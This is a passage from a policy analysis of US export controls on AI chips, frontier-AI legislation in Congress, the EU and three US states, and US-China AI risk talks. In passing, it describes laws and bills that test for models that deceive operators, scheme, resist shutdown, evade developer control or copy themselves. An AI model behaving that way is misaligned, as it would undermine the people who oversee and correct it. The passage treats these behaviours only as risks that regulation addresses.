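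Of the three bills, the Chip Security Act has the most obvious use for safety. A government that can locate chips after they are sold could use the same technology to check a future agreement on large training runs, which existing export controls can't do. But the tracking requirement would cover only chips that leave the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, described the purpose of tracking as finding out "what country" a chip goes to. BIS would know no more about the largest American clusters than it does now.

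### What changed with the president

BIS almost completely reversed its position on the H200. In 2024 it presumed that selling the chip to Alibaba would harm national security, but in 2026 it approved the sale of 75,000 to Alibaba, citing national security. Within weeks of the president's announcement, BIS adopted his position on whether to allow sales, much faster than Allison's theory would predict.

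BIS's methods changed much less. It still measured chips by the score it had introduced in 2022, set its limits close to the scores of particular products, sent applications to the same departments and refused to license the newest chips for China. Allison would expect this continuity. These methods affected which chips exceeded the limits, but a president could set the limits wherever he liked.

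The Megaspeed dispute is better evidence that the choice of agency matters. The Commerce Department may have left Megaspeed alone after Trump agreed to act, much as Allison suspected the US Navy of disregarding President Kennedy over the blockade of Cuba. But the people who delayed were the president's own appointees, not career staff with old habits. Their resistance also favoured trade, and the department's role in promoting American business could have made its leaders more receptive to Nvidia than the Pentagon's leaders would have been.

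Even that explanation has a problem, because the Treasury is also an economic department, and Bessent led the push for controls. The two men's personal convictions may explain the dispute as much as their jobs do. In any case, the strongest pressure for confrontation in 2026 came from outside BIS, namely the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and both parties in Congress.

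## Frontier AI oversight placed outside the export bureau

Since September 2023, US senators have proposed giving oversight of frontier AI to an independent licensing body, the Energy Department or a new office in the Commerce Department, among others. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that assign it to regulators with no role in export control. Defenders of BIS's role say it governed compute because no other agency could. These proposals and laws help show how much of the work needed an export agency, and whether placing it elsewhere leads to a different view of the danger.

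### Four options from four senators

On 16 April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework for overseeing frontier AI. It covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, and were either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

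Under the framework, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of compute would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would tell the government before they started training a model, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, and protect the model from theft. They would then need a licence to release it. The government could let anyone download a low-risk model and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. BIS's 2024 survey had collected answers from developers but had not given the bureau any power over releases.

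The senators left open who should do all this. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces their four options and the reasons for each:

- An interagency body could draw on experts from several departments and keep those departments in touch. Its model would be the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies.
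- The Commerce Department could use NIST and BIS together.
- The Energy Department knew high-performance computing, oversaw the national laboratories and had long experience with classified information.
- A new agency would suit risks that didn't fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

BIS appears only in the Commerce option, where it would share the work with NIST. Wherever Congress put the job, the senators wanted AI scientists and engineers to do it, along with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security on loan from other agencies. BIS had few people who could judge an AI model. But the argument from necessity is largely about time, and the senators didn't estimate how long any option would take to set up.

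The framework left out the danger of people losing control of an AI system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about that danger, praised the senators for taking extreme risks seriously. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), it asked them to cover autonomous systems that might cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people used them.

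The sponsors also talked a good deal about rivals. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a statement published by Reed's office, Romney described the aim as stopping "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from misusing AI, and Moran wanted American innovators to keep a competitive edge over adversaries. The senators combined a plan to license American models with a promise to stay ahead of other countries before they had settled on an agency, so BIS's habits can't explain their language.

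### The bill for a safety review office

On 19 December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework. They called it the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, although its main purpose was to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The bill would have placed the office in the Commerce Department but outside BIS. The office would have had its own under secretary, equal in rank to the head of BIS, and a $50 million authorisation, five times the AI Safety Institute's annual budget.

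Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to test it with an evaluation the office designed and send in the results. The office could then have spent up to 90 days reviewing the model, and could have banned its release if the safeguards were too weak. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model would have risked up to ten years in prison, and other breaches could have cost up to $1 million a day. No federal agency has had powers like these over American AI models.

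The bill had two large gaps. Contrary to MIRI's advice, it let the office require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. And the review applied only when a developer gave outsiders access to a model. A company that used a dangerous model only in its own laboratory would have had to follow the office's testing and security standards, but the office couldn't have banned that use.

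The bill would have required companies that sell chips or rent out compute to check only their foreign customers. BIS had proposed much the same limit for cloud companies in January 2024, but it was acting under IEEPA, which requires a foreign element. The senators were writing a new law and could have included American customers, as Egan and Heim had suggested in 2023. Their choice suggests that the readiness to check foreigners and trust Americans was common in Washington and didn't depend on export or sanctions law.

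The senators may have copied the limit on customer checks from BIS, though, since their bill used BIS's control-list categories, including 3A090 and 4A090, to define the chips it covered. If so, the bureau had some influence on a plan that was supposed to work without it.

The bill had almost no chance of becoming law, because that Congress ended two weeks later. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

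### Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing and testing plans

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed a broader scheme in September 2023, about seven weeks before Biden's order. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) reported that companies would have needed a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would have issued the licences. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, this body could have audited applicants, and people could have sued AI companies for breaches of privacy and other harms.

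The senators' plan also sought to limit exports of AI technology to adversaries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists "Defend National Security and International Competition" as one of the plan's five pillars. Export controls would have dealt with foreign buyers, while a separate licensing body judged models at home. CSET's executive director had told a House committee that June that the country might need a new organisation to license AI software. Former CSET staff had helped shape the 2022 chip controls, so at least some people close to that policy didn't assume that an export bureau should do everything.

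Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The licensing scheme never became law. On 29 September 2025, he and Hawley introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Energy Department to test advanced models.

The department would have 90 days to start the programme. Anyone who used more than 10^26 operations to develop a model would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused couldn't release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

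Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covered loss of control, a danger the Romney group had left out. The Energy Department would test for models that deceive their operators, resist being shut down or pursue goals their designers didn't intend. The bill's definition of loss of control includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which is broad enough to cover many ordinary software faults. The tests would also cover foreign adversaries' use of AI as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties and workers. The bill's stated purposes are to give Congress evidence for regulation and to protect American citizens. It mentions economic competitiveness among the things AI could put at risk, but sets no goal of beating another country.

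The bill is weaker than it looks because a developer must take part in testing but doesn't have to pass. If the department found that a model schemed against its operators, it would send the developer a report, and the developer could still release the model. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent oversight to Congress, including possible licences and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

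The Department of Energy builds nuclear weapons and is used to secrecy, and the bill calls for classified testing. The public might therefore learn less from the department than from the AI Safety Institute, which published the flaws it found in Claude's safeguards. The arrangement is untested because the bill has not advanced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no action after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

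### The laws in Europe and three states

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027.

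| Law | Regulator | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Foreign rivals in its purposes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, part of the European Commission | More than 10^25 training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | More than 10^26 operations; most duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
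| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Same as California | Same publications; register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not in its statement of intent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | Same as California | Similar to New York; safety framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No purposes clause |

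The European threshold is ten times lower than the American ones. A cluster of 25,000 H100s at 40 percent of maximum speed performs 10^19 operations per second, so it reaches the European threshold in:

10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

The same cluster would need 116 days to reach the compute threshold in the state laws. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold if it is capable enough, which partly addresses the criticism that compute is a crude measure of danger.

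Legislators in all three states defined catastrophic risk in much the same way, as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident could involve a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, commits a cyberattack without human supervision, or evades its developer's control. The preamble to the EU Act also mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves.

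The state laws also cover dangers inside an AI company. Every three months, large developers normally have to send the regulator a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Export law largely doesn't cover such models, and the Romney group's bill wouldn't have allowed a ban on using them. So the American rules that deal most directly with internal models were written by state legislators, working without any export or defence statute.

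None of the states can stop a release because a model is dangerous. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement before operating in the state, but the statement covers ownership and contact details. Otherwise the states mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules and penalise them for breaking those rules, so a developer with weak rules might still comply. The EU's AI Office has more power, since it can examine a model itself and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

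The fines differ even more. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a first fine of $1 million from New York would be 0.002 percent of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 3 percent. Such a company might worry more about bad publicity than about the New York fine.

### Different regulators, similar rules

The state laws offer an unusual chance to separate the effect of a law from the effect of the agency that administers it. California and Illinois gave most of the administrative work to disaster-preparedness officials, while New York gave it to its bank and insurance regulator. Yet Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and Illinois copied much of its text from those two states. If the type of agency determined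 how a government sees AI, a bank regulator and a disaster agency should have been given different problems to solve.

But legislators chose the framing here, and two of the three regulators have barely started work. The agencies' habits may show later, when officials decide which reports to follow up and which companies to investigate. In Lawfare, Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) has already suggested one way New York's bank regulators could use what they know, proposing that states exchange confidential AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

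Nationality also matters much less in these laws than in BIS's rules, which often depend on where a company's parent is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". On paper, if Alibaba trained a large enough model and offered it in California, it would have to file the same reports as Google. A state would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets, but that enforcement problem doesn't mean the law targets China.

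### Seeing and stopping chips

None of these laws could have replaced the October 2022 chip controls. The state laws regulate developers and have no rules on selling chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the dispute over diverted Nvidia chips, would have no obligations under California's law unless it trained a frontier model itself. Developers have to count the operations they use in training to know whether a law applies to them, but they don't have to tell the states how many chips they have, where the chips are or where they got them.

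The Constitution also leaves states little room to add such rules, because it gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A state ban on selling chips to China would probably fail for similar reasons.

The EU's AI Office learns a little more, since developers have to document the computing resources they used in training. But it doesn't control exports. National governments issue export licences in Europe, and the Dutch government decides whether the manufacturer ASML may send its lithography machines to China.

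The federal proposals would have given officials more information about hardware. Under the Romney group's bill, owners of data centres with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second would have reported their locations, and chip sellers would have reported suspicious foreign customers. Much of this information would have filled gaps in BIS's own records. But the new office couldn't have refused an export, so if it had found a buyer who planned to pass chips to the Chinese army, it would have had to ask BIS to act.

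BIS was therefore hard to replace for controlling chips abroad, much more so than for overseeing models at home. The two jobs are still connected, because anyone enforcing a limit on training would want to know who has the chips. A separate safety agency would have needed access to BIS's licence records, but GAO had found that even the departments that review licences couldn't easily get all of BIS's information.

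### How much necessity explains

The best argument for using BIS in 2023 is speed, since the bureau met Biden's 90-day deadline. By contrast, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the office that will enforce it did not make its first full-time hire until September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general did not announce her own AI enforcement unit until that November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

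BIS's head start matters less over time, especially since its reporting duty ended when Biden's order did. Legislation can also pass faster than it did in Europe. California passed SB 53 within nine months of its introduction, though lawmakers had spent much of 2024 on a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Defenders can fairly answer that state laws like California's might not pass in Congress. Democratic governors signed all three state laws, while a federal bill needs support from both parties. The federal proposals had sponsors from both parties but never came close to passing. That is some evidence that no federal alternative was available, though the Romney group introduced its bill too late for a real test.

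A president could also have given the reporting duty to the Energy Department under the same Defense Production Act, without going through Congress. Energy's laboratories could probably have judged the answers on nuclear and biological risks better than BIS could, though the department would have had to build up the survey work that BIS was already doing. Necessity therefore explains BIS's control over chip exports well, but only partly explains its role in asking American developers about their models.

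These cases also bear on the worry that BIS's involvement made a safety law seem less urgent. States passed their laws after Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025, which fits that theory. But California's legislature had already passed its stricter bill in August 2024, while BIS was still preparing its reporting rule, so the federal work hadn't persuaded lawmakers there that the problem was being handled.

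### Washington's attempt to override the states

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Secretary to list state laws he considered too burdensome. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later.

Trump's order described the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI. The White House was thus using rivalry to justify removing safety rules that had nothing to do with BIS. This is probably the clearest sign that moving oversight to another agency wouldn't have protected it from that argument. European regulators have faced related pressure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act on high-risk uses as part of a wider effort to make European companies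 more competitive.

To override the states, the administration has to win in court, pressure them with federal funding, or persuade Congress to preempt their laws. Illinois passed SB 315 after the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three states had in effect set a national standard, because developers offer their models nationwide.

New York and Illinois left room for a federal regulator. New York can accept an incident report filed under a federal rule at least as strict as its own, and Illinois can do the same if the federal rule also requires comparable outside audits. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have let developers meet some of its requirements by agreeing to follow safety requirements under the EU AI Act. These legislators seem to have cared more about what developers had to do than about which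 government checked it.

The effect of pre-emption on this comparison depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress gave a federal agency similar duties, American developers would still face rules written for safety, perhaps backed by better technical staff. If Congress or the courts removed the state laws without replacing them, the largest developers would still owe safety reports to the EU but to no American government. BIS's export controls would then be the main binding American rules on frontier AI.

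## Talks with China on AI risk

Neither country's rules can stop a company in the other from building a dangerous model, so some AI risks call for agreements between the two governments. Critics say the chip controls have made these agreements harder to reach. Even if they are right, that counts against using BIS only if China cared which agency ran the controls.

### China's countermeasures

On 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip rule, China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first step in a trade dispute. Its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls. The US government replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle national security questions. The complaint was unlikely to change the rule, because the WTO's appeals body had stopped working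 in 2019, so a losing government could block a ruling by appealing.

China had more power over minerals. It produces most of the world's refined gallium, germanium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips, magnets and weapons. Several of its limits on exporting them closely followed American or allied measures:

| Date | Chinese measure | Step shortly before it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on chipmaking equipment, which Washington had sought |
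| October 2023 | Licences for some kinds of graphite | BIS's revised chip rule, three days earlier |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New BIS chip controls, one day earlier |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare-earth metals | President Trump's tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls | BIS's rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, ten days earlier |

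The timing of China's measures suggests retaliation, although China usually cited its own national security, and the April 2025 measure was a response to tariffs. In October 2025, China also borrowed an American method by claiming authority over some goods made abroad with small amounts of its rare earths, much as BIS claims authority over foreign chips made with American tools.

China's complaints have hardly changed in four years. On 16 November 2026, BIS announced its rule on remote access to AI chips. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of having "generalized the concept of national security" and abused export controls, almost exactly its complaint of 2022. It also threatened countermeasures, according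 to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned AI safety or threatened to stop discussing it.

### From Bletchley to Lima

The two governments had no official dialogue on AI before the October 2022 controls, so the controls can't have ended one. The first contacts came a year later, soon after BIS tightened the chip rule on 17 October 2023. Two weeks after that change, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended for the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, for China. Both countries signed the summit's declaration on AI risks. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation among those risks. Wu said that all countries, whatever their size,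 had equal rights to develop and use AI, which was probably an indirect reference to the chip controls.

President Xi Jinping met President Biden at Woodside, California, on 15 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Biden that holding back China's technology was an attempt to contain its development. Biden answered that he would keep American technology from being used against American security. Xi evidently believed, or at least wanted Biden to hear, that the controls were containment, but the two still agreed at that meeting that their governments would hold talks on AI.

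The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department as leaders of the American delegation, which also included Commerce officials. China sent officials from its Foreign Ministry, four other government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. WIRED had named Chhabra, who worked for the president rather than BIS, as one of the people behind the chip controls.

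At the meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese took a "stern stance" on American restrictions on their AI industry, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) repeated the Foreign Ministry's warm description of the talks, but the newsletter Geopolitechs found "very limited consensus" and no agreement. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

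The most concrete result of the Biden years came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no way to check compliance, but it dealt with one of the gravest possible uses of AI. Xi again objected to the controls, saying that "small yard, high fence", Sullivan's name for strict limits on a small number of technologies, was no way for a major country to behave. BIS added more chip controls 16 days after the meeting, and China banned the mineral sales the next day.

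### Trade officials take over

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. By China's account, Xi listed AI among several areas where the two countries could cooperate, but neither side announced an agreement on AI risk. The meeting's main result was a trade truce, in which China suspended its October mineral controls for a year and the United States suspended the BIS rule that had preceded them. Trump said he and Xi had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

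Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the US and Chinese leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The chip industry was also prominent on that trip. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai described how Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wasn't on the first list of business leaders, boarded the US president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska.

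The first session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer took part for the United States (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted to AI alone since Trump returned to office. The Chinese Commerce Ministry described the talks as part of a larger negotiation, saying the two countries had held them "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the same round as talks on tariffs (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

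Later that week Xi visited Washington. The governments established a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests that week. Neither announcement mentioned the controls.

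On 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, BIS announced the remote-access rule. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and in the same interview he defended the new limits on remote access (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is his summary of a conversation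 and not a published text.

### Why controls could make safety proposals look like containment

The critics argue that because China is behind the United States, an agreement to limit the largest training runs could preserve the American lead, even though it would hold back whoever was about to carry one out. Chinese officials had already heard Sullivan say that he wanted the largest possible lead. If the US government then proposed a limit on AI for everyone's safety, they could reasonably suspect that it wanted to keep that lead.

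Checking such an agreement would raise further suspicions. Inspectors would have to know where each country's advanced chips were and what they were being used for. China might have to reveal smuggled chips, or the foreign data centres where its companies rented computing power. American officials could then use the information to tighten the controls.

Some Chinese evidence supports this suspicion. Before the September talks, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and they expected more controls to follow (Asia Times, 2026). Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that the worsening US-China relationship was harming cooperation on AI's risks, but chips were only one part of that relationship.

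Other governments have made the link too. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's representative warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a thinly veiled attack on US export controls. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched that July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The controls may therefore have helped China recruit partners for its own version of AI governance, although many of them had other reasons to join.

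These statements show that the argument is common, but not that it persuaded the officials who decide whether China cooperates. Chinese diplomats want the controls lifted, so they have good reason to say the controls harm cooperation whether or not they believe it. Better evidence would be a specific safety proposal that China refused because of the controls. The official record from Bletchley to Shenzhen contains many protests about chips, but they came alongside agreements on AI.

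But those agreements were easy. Reporting an incident or promising to keep a human in command requires little of China and reveals nothing about its chips. A limit on training would require much more, and the two governments haven't reached that stage, where distrust of American motives would matter most. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought AI talks could not be fully separated from the broader relationship and expected the export controls to remain a sore point.

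### Chips as bargaining power

Supporters can answer that the controls give Washington something to offer in talks. China wants better chips, as Xi's request in September showed, so a US president could promise to allow sales if Chinese developers tested their models or let inspectors into data centres. If there were no controls, China could buy the chips without agreeing to either condition.

The weakness of this argument is that Washington has bargained for other things. Lutnick linked H20 sales to rare-earth magnets, and in Busan the United States agreed to suspend a BIS rule in exchange for China suspending mineral controls. None of the agreements the two governments announced between 2023 and 2026 traded chips for a safety commitment. The mineral controls also gave China bargaining power, which it might have been slower to use if the United States hadn't restricted chips first.

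A president who wants to bargain with the controls must also be willing to loosen them, and Sullivan's policy left little room for that. Trump was more willing to allow chip sales, but by late 2026 China had become less interested in them. Bessent attributed China's "paucity of orders" for the H200 to its effort to build its own chips, although he thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese chips improve, an offer to loosen the controls will be worth less to China each year.

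The talks in autumn 2026 don't look much like a bargain either. China agreed to the incident channel without winning looser export controls, and Xi discussed military AI with Trump three days after Washington tightened them. The simpler explanation is that both leaders wanted these modest agreements for their own sake, though Xi may have hoped for concessions later. An incident channel makes either country less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, which is useful to China however many chips it has.

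### What else has limited the talks

Disputes over Taiwan have disrupted official contacts more clearly than chip controls have. In August 2022, two months before BIS's first AI chip rule, China cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later it agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and AI. So China has been ready to stop talks over a dispute, but it didn't quit the AI dialogue over the chip controls.

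The two governments also wanted different things in Geneva. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the dialogue, like earlier climate talks, largely as a way to steady relations, while the United States saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks might have achieved little even without US export controls on chips.

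American officials were cautious too. China-US Focus expected them to keep resisting joint technical projects, for the same security reasons that made them unlikely to relax export controls. They also worried about foreign interference in American elections. Some American arguments for the talks were themselves based on rivalry. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials saying that the talks would offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would give Chinese officials who read it good reason to share less.

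The clearest reluctance in September 2026 came from Trump, who approved the incident channel but hesitated to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and said China agreed. Xi, standing beside him hours later, said AI must always remain under human control. Xi may have been trying to appeal to foreign audiences, but in public Trump wanted to promise less than Xi did. Trump's reluctance was a harmful effect of the rivalry framing, and it didn't depend on China's view of the controls.

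### Would another department have seemed less hostile?

The public record gives little reason to think that China would have accepted the same chip restrictions from another department. China has complained mostly about losing access to chips and about the reach of American law over foreign companies, and both would be the same whichever department issued the rule.

China's reaction to other agencies' measures supports this. In August 2023 Biden ordered the Treasury to limit American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry denounced the order as economic coercion and technological bullying. In October 2026 the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, which was a purchasing decision rather than an export control. The Chinese Commerce Ministry voiced "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition", according to Xinhua's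 *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A month later the ministry used much the same language about the remote-access rule.

That rule is the closest thing to a direct test. BIS publicly said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, yet the two Chinese ministries objected to it in their usual terms. Bessent had led the push for tighter controls and was also China's main counterpart in the AI dialogue. If the Chinese government believed that officials who restricted chips couldn't be trusted to discuss safety, it is strange that it accepted him. Trump chose him, so China may not have been able to get someone else, but it could have refused to hold the dialogue.

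The choice of negotiators may matter more than the choice of regulator. The Foreign Ministry's Yang Tao co-chaired the Geneva talks. By October 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson had told a reporter to ask the department in charge about the next AI meeting (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). Fudan University analysts expected moving AI to the trade teams to turn the dialogue towards export controls and model governance. That would make it easier to exchange chips for safety commitments, but also to give up a safety commitment for something unrelated, such as soybean sales.

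The choice of agency is more likely to matter when researchers need to work together. BIS's Entity List makes American organisations cautious about dealing with anyone on it. After BIS added Huawei in 2019, the engineers' association IEEE briefly barred the company's staff from reviewing papers. BIS later wrote an exemption for work on technical standards and in 2022 extended it to other listed companies, which shows that the bureau can protect useful cooperation. But in January 2025 it listed Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that had signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul eight months earlier. BIS had military reasons, and several departments vote on additions to the list, but the listing still put a legal obstacle between American experts and one of the few Chinese developers that had made such commitments.

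BIS would also be a poor choice to verify a future agreement on AI training. A Chinese official might tell a neutral inspector where a cluster is, but would have much less reason to tell the agency that investigates chip smuggling and can blacklist the cluster's owner. China might not trust a separate American body either, since it could pass the information to BIS. But a treaty could forbid that, or give the work to an international agency. Giving the work to an international agency would be harder if only export enforcers knew how to track chips.

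Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the talks also need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, because without them support from leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". That fairly describes what Trump and Xi created in September. Bessent has offered to exchange testing methods with China, but the administration told CAISI, the small American centre that develops them, to stop publishing its assessments.
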